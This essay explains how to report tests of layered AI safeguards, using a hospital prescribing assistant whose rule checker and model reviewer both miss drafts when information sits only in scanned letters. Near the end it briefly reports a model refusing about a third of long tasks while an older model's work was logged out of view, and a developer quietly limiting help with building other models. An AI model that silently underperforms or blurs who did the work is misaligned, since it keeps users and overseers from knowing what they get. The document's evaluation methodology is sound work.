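The repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment supports this. Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and the groups averaged 131. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.3. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times per million inputs, while the other 47 averaged 173.

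Knight and Leveson similarly concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it doesn't work. They suggested that using more versions might make up the difference.

Correlation matters most when choosing which layer to add, because another model judge may add its full cost and false alarms while stopping few additional harmful outputs. Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled system. The measurement is essential because a layer can work differently from the others and still perform poorly.

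### Reporting joint misses

The most important figure is the measured failure rate of the whole system, which includes the effect of any correlation between the layers. For the hospital, this is 5 of 120 hazardous requests. The report should also give the number of harmful drafts that each layer missed and the number that both missed, all from the same set. In the hospital's set of 36 harmful drafts, one layer missed 12, the other missed 9, and both missed the same 5. Readers can calculate *φ*, the predicted product and Yang's score from these counts.

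The product of the layers' miss rates is useful only beside the measured result, as in "Both layers missed 5 of 36 harmful drafts (interval 6.1% to 28.7%), where independence predicts 3." The statement "The layers miss 33% and 25%, so together they miss 8%" describes a hypothetical system whose layers fail independently. With more than two layers, evaluators should state how many outputs got past all of them, because correlations between pairs don't determine that number.

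The same caution applies when the hospital adds a safeguard after the test. Suppose it asks a pharmacist to check every released draft, and pharmacists usually catch 46% of prescribing errors. The five failed drafts have already got past a rule checker and a language model, so they may be the ones that pharmacists find hardest too. Multiplying five by the 54% of errors that pharmacists miss gives 2.7 failures, but this assumes pharmacists would catch these errors at their usual rate. Until pharmacists have checked drafts like these, the hospital can say only that between none and all five would still get through.

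## What a results section should contain and what published reports leave out

The hospital's evaluators now have dozens of figures, and the results section has to arrange them for people who may stop reading halfway. One workable order is:

1. the claim the test is meant to support, and the exact configuration;
2. the number of cases, how they relate to one another, and any that dropped out;
3. the whole system's failures, with an interval;
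4. severe failures, with an upper bound;
5. false alarms;
6. baselines on the same cases;
7. what each layer adds;
8. joint misses;
9. how the graders worked and how often they disagreed;
10. a description of every failure;
11. the limits of the test, including who paid for it.

The whole system's failure rate comes first, followed by the figures for each layer, which matter most to whoever maintains or redesigns the system. The evaluators can describe every failure here because there are only five. If there were 500, they could describe a random sample and count the rest by type.

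### The hospital's results

Two rows of the table below need new figures. Suppose that the previous release raised 18 false alarms on the same 200 ordinary requests, and that two pharmacists read the model's outputs for all 120 hazardous requests without seeing the layers' verdicts. They agreed that 33 outputs were harmful and disagreed about six others. A third pharmacist judged three of those six harmful, which gives the total of 36. The full system had released two of the six disputed outputs, and the third pharmacist judged one of those two harmful.

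| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the assistant release a harmful order when a clinician makes a hazardous request in good faith? |
| Configuration | Release 2.3, with the rule checker and reviewer on at their live settings; one draft per request; first run, before any fixes |
| Cases | 120 hazardous requests (30 handwritten scenarios in four wordings each) and 200 ordinary requests; none dropped out |
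| Failures | 5/120 (4.2%). The 95% interval is 1.8% to 9.4% if the requests are independent, and about 1.4% to 11.7% if wordings are as closely related as the five failures suggest |
| Severe failures | 0/120. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 9.5% if each scenario counts as one case, and 2.5% if all the requests are independent |
| False alarms | 22/200 (11.0%, interval 7.4% to 16.1%) |
| Baselines | Model alone: 36 failures, 4 false alarms. Previous release: 11 and 18. Blocking everything: 0 and 200. Current practice: not tested |
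| Layers | Without the rule checker: 4 more failures, 7 fewer false alarms. Without the reviewer: 7 more failures, 10 fewer false alarms |
| Joint misses | Of 36 harmful drafts, the rule checker missed 12, the reviewer missed 9 and both missed the same 5 (13.9%, interval 6.1% to 28.7%). Independence predicts 3 |
| Grading | Two pharmacists read everything and a third settled 6 disagreements. Different rulings would have given between 4 and 6 failures |

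The five failures came from three scenarios:

- **Scenario 7 (two wordings, moderate harm).** The assistant ordered a standard dose of gabapentin, a drug that the kidneys clear, for a patient with kidney disease. The only kidney result was in a scanned letter, which neither layer can read.
- **Scenario 19 (two wordings, minor harm).** The assistant ordered paracetamol for a patient already taking a combined tablet that contains it, which put the daily total slightly over the limit. The rule checker treated the tablets as separate drugs, and the reviewer didn't add up the doses.
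- **Scenario 26 (one wording, moderate harm).** The assistant ordered two days of ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. Another hospital had prescribed the warfarin, and only its discharge letter mentioned it. In the other three wordings, the doctor's request mentioned it too.

All three moderate failures therefore have the same cause, a letter that neither layer can read. The hospital could make such letters readable, or send every order for a patient with unread letters to a pharmacist. A reader would not have found either fix from the percentages in the table.

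Case-by-case results have long been rare in AI research. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. It describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another of its examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer, yet missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital would want to know about such errors before letting an AI assistant replace a pharmacist's check.

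Full transcripts can reveal more than scores. In its comment on a NIST draft, Princeton University describes a customer-service test in which a language model checked complete records of what AI agents did. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the agents' accuracy scores could not have shown.

The caveats can go in one paragraph after the list of failures:

> These results describe release 2.3 on hazardous requests, which are a small part of the hospital's daily orders. Our pharmacists wrote the 30 scenarios, and the intervals don't account for dangers they didn't think of. We saw no severe failures, but the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Clinicians made each request once and in good faith, so we can't say what would happen if someone kept rewording a request to get around the controls. We counted every blocked order as a success, although a pharmacist might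 later release it by mistake. We haven't yet compared the assistant with pharmacists' current practice because too few pharmacists were available during the test. The assistant's developer paid for the evaluation but did not choose the cases or see them beforehand.

Each sentence in that paragraph could change somebody's decision. The medical director would learn nothing about this test from a shorter caveat such as "Results may not generalise to other settings", because that is true of every test.

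### Two misleading sentences

A press office could truthfully derive this sentence from the table: "The assistant handled 98.4% of requests without causing harm, and made no severe errors." The arithmetic is right, since 315 of 320 requests did not lead to a harmful order. But 200 of those requests were ordinary, and the sentence counts the 22 that the system wrongly blocked as successes. A better version is:

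> On 120 hazardous requests, the assistant released five harmful orders (4.2%). None was severe, but a test of 30 scenarios can't rule out a severe failure rate of up to 9.5%.

The developer might prefer to write about the layers: "Two independent safety layers stop 86% of harmful orders." They did stop 31 of 36. However, many people will take "independent" to mean that the layers miss different things, when the developer may mean only that different teams built them. The sentence also leaves out the cost. A corrected version is:

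> The two layers stopped 31 of the model's 36 harmful drafts and blocked 18 ordinary requests that the model would have answered. Both layers missed the other five harmful drafts. If the layers failed independently, we would expect three such misses, but 36 drafts are too few to tell whether their failures are related.

The corrections are longer, but each still fits in a press release.

### What existing guidance covers

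Most guidance on reporting AI evaluations concerns tests of what a model can do. Two documents are specific enough to compare with the hospital's table. One is *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's ministry for innovation and industry. The other is STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, which includes a checklist and a three-page template.

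| Item in the hospital's report | ISED | STREAM checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Yes | Yes, including active safety controls |
| Number of cases | Partly, in describing the data | Yes |
| Interval | Yes | Yes |
| Upper bound on severe failures | No | No |
| False alarms | No | No |
| Baselines | Partly, other models' scores | Yes |
| Contribution of each layer | No | Partly, results under other test conditions |
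| Joint misses | No | No |
| Grader checks | Yes | Yes |
| Description of failures | No | Partly, one example question and response |
| Limits | Yes | Partly, what would disprove the conclusion |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes | No |

The gaps reflect the documents' purpose. False alarms and joint misses hardly matter in a test of whether a model knows how to grow a virus. An evaluator could follow both documents fully and still leave out most of what is specific to a layered system.

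STREAM also has useful items that the hospital's table lacks. It calls for reports to state which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators decided this in advance. The hospital could write, "We decided before testing to keep the assistant off the wards if it had a single severe failure." Other items cover the time allowed for interpreting the results before release and any disagreements over what they mean. If one of the hospital's pharmacists thought the assistant unsafe, the medical director should hear about it.

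ISED illustrates its advice on intervals with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, for a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It adds that a second model with 87 right might not really be better, because the two intervals overlap. That is correct, but overlap is a poor test when both models answer the same questions. Suppose the second model instead got 90 right, the same 83 as the first plus seven more. The intervals would still overlap (roughly 74% to 89% and 83% to 94%), yet an exact paired test would give *p* = 0.016. A hospital that relied on overlap could miss a real difference between two releases.

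NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, is aimed mainly at technical staff. The agency released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide's last part covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and making suitably qualified claims. It suggests considering results for individual test items as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

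Princeton University asked NIST to add the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, because frequent harmless failures may be easier to accept than a rare catastrophe. It also wants claims to specify whether a person supervises the system, since an agent that is right 90% of the time might be good enough to assist someone but not to work alone. Pharmacists at the hospital see only blocked drafts, so the hospital should report that its assistant works unsupervised whenever both layers approve a draft.

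In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was still citing the draft of NIST's guide. The network's own document recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document doesn't cover safeguard tests, but this recommendation applies to them too.

NIST has since drafted guidance on other subjects. In July, it released templates for public documents about AI systems. In November, it published a draft on "uplift", which is how much AI improves people's performance at a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments until 22 February. An uplift study could help the hospital find out whether pharmacists do better with the assistant than without it.

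Medical researchers have their own checklists, which a hospital may find more familiar. STARD-AI (2025) extends a long-standing checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, which already called for a table of test results against patients' true condition, confidence intervals, and an explanation of how researchers handled inconclusive results. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies of language models in medicine, with different items for different tasks and study designs. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small trials of a decision-support system with real patients, and calls for reporting significant errors, including their apparent causes and possible effects on care. The hospital would need it once clinicians start using the assistant on the wards.

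European guidance is less concrete about layout. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers developers of the most capable models, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test measures what it appears to measure, without faults such as a broken grader. External validity means that the results also hold under real conditions, and reproducibility means that others can repeat them. The hospital isn't such a developer, but the requirement helps identify where its report is weakest. The report gives good evidence of internal validity, but its external validity depends on how well 30 handwritten scenarios represent the wards.

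### What published reports leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria out of 23, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met any of the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what would have disproved the conclusions.

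Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they overstate how well any single report did. Counting only each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

One report often left out what another included. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no intervals, so readers could not tell from any one report whether the gap between the model and the experts was larger than chance would explain.

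The test format can also hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test where the model picks a single answer. When the test's developers later used a harder version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the developers hadn't yet published their recommended version. Even so, OpenAI could have added a sentence warning readers that the easier format might hide a difference in capability.

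The audit probably shows better reporting than is typical, because Reed and colleagues chose companies with comparatively detailed reports. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies had a chance to object, but Reed and colleagues acknowledge that some judgements were subjective. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit can't show whether the standard has improved reporting.

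A much larger audit covers benchmark results of every kind. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Every result from a test of AI agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on what the agent could use.

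For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent party had reported results. On average, the independent reports included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' reports included none.

In the audit, the median benchmark's documentation was only 10.7% complete, or three fields out of 28. This figure measures what someone could find in the combined record, which may be less than the benchmark's creators wrote down. Reuel and colleagues take many of the fields from automatically generated summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore had no summary, and some of the missing information may well exist in a paper that the software did not process.

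Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of those differences may be noise.

### Naming the configuration of a commercial model

A failure rate reported for "the model" can be ambiguous when a company releases the same model as more than one product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

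The safeguards also change between versions. In its September 2026 system card, a report published with a new model, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks the same kinds of risky exchanges as Fable 5 but allows some work on finding software vulnerabilities. A hospital that bought such a model as its reviewer would have to record the product, the version and the safeguards in force on the test day.

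*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers scored Fable 5, which could hand a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. In a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched models partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log instead of in the response, so anyone who saved only the responses could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work.

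Publishing both scores, as Vals AI did, is the best of these solutions because buyers who will have the older model as a backup can use one score, and buyers who won't have it can use the other.

Some published cards already pair the right results. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the model's handling of harmful requests together with its refusals of harmless ones. It also compares the model with and without safety instructions in its prompt, the same comparison as switching one of the hospital's layers on and off, and finds that the instructions help in both single exchanges and longer conversations. The summary describes the refusal rate as "among the lowest", which ranks the model without giving a count, although a count such as "22 of 200" would fit in a summary.

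### What evaluators may withhold

ISED recommends publishing details by default, except for test questions that contain hazardous information, methods of defeating safeguards, and test sets that developers might train on. It distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the results, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of each vulnerability to fix it.

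When evaluators withhold the questions, they can still explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps add invented examples. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the missing details to an independent body and including that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in their audit, so a company didn't lose credit for keeping a secret responsibly. They also recommend publishing one sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary. Claude Opus 4's report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required reasoning or only recall.

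The most sensitive information about a layered system is the description of its joint misses, because each one shows a way to get past every layer. A dishonest employee who learned that neither of the hospital's layers reads scanned letters could use this to obtain a drug. The hospital could give the full descriptions to its developer and to other hospitals with the same system, and publish only "three failures involved information that the layers could not read". It can publish the rest once it has fixed the problem.

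Publishing the number of joint misses reveals almost nothing sensitive. The hospital could even publish a file with one row for each of its 320 requests. Each row would list a scenario number, the layers' verdicts, the graders' decisions and the severity of any harm, but no text. Anyone could then recalculate nearly every figure in the table, check how the failures cluster, or try a different definition of a severe failure. Burnell and colleagues want journals and funders to require case-by-case results. They note that researchers get little reward for preparing such files and may fear that others will find mistakes in their work.

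Keeping a test set private so that developers can't train on it has a larger drawback, because outsiders can't check the questions for errors. ISED warns that holding back a small part isn't enough, since developers can generate similar questions from whatever evaluators release. It suggests withholding a large proportion, but notes that experts still disagree on how much. Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on the public and private questions. If it does much better on the public ones, it has probably seen them before.

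### Box-ticking and unread caveats

A checklist can make a bad test look good. McCaslin and colleagues make clear that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a company could fully document a test that was much too easy. ISED also warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming. If regulators rewarded complete reports, companies would have a reason to put something in every field.

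The hospital's table is somewhat harder to game because most of its rows require a number. An evaluator can answer "Did you measure uncertainty?" with a tick, but has to do the calculation to write "1.8% to 9.4%". Evaluators should also be able to write "not tested" without losing credit. Otherwise, they may fill the row with a poor baseline, such as one tired pharmacist reviewing 120 orders in an afternoon, and a wrong number would do more harm than a missing one.

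Checklists also create work, and Reuel and colleagues observe that documentation evaluators must fill in by hand has not been widely adopted. Their own system collects information from existing sources and marks what is missing. It gives no grades or pass marks, which reduces the incentive to game it but also the pressure to improve. The hospital's evaluators would have little extra work because they can calculate most of the table from the stored drafts and verdicts. The descriptions of the failures and the pharmacists' reading take longer, and software should not fill them in.

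Readers can miss important details in a thorough report if it is long. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and a regular reader of these cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to having skipped parts of it. In one easily missed passage, Anthropic disclosed that it had started limiting the model's usefulness for developing other advanced language models. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and Willison (2026) quoted it at length under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". An evaluator who missed it could easily have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability.

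Policy staff told Reuel and colleagues that they have little time to piece together technical results. The team's answer is to offer two views of the same record: a detailed one for researchers and a plain summary with three fixed headings. For the hospital, the summary might be:

- **What it measures:** how often the assistant releases a harmful order after a hazardous request.
- **Main caveat:** the test covered 30 handwritten scenarios and can't rule out a severe failure rate of up to 9.5%.
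- **Intended for:** deciding whether to start a supervised trial on one ward.

People who tried the system liked it, and one was struck by how much time it saved. The team hasn't yet tested systematically whether the summaries help people understand the results, and a summary can mislead if its author picks a harmless caveat as the main one. Before it publishes, the hospital could show the summary and the table to a few ward managers and ask each what share of the hospital's daily orders will go wrong. If anyone answers "4.2%", that person has misread the result, and the evaluators should rewrite the summary.
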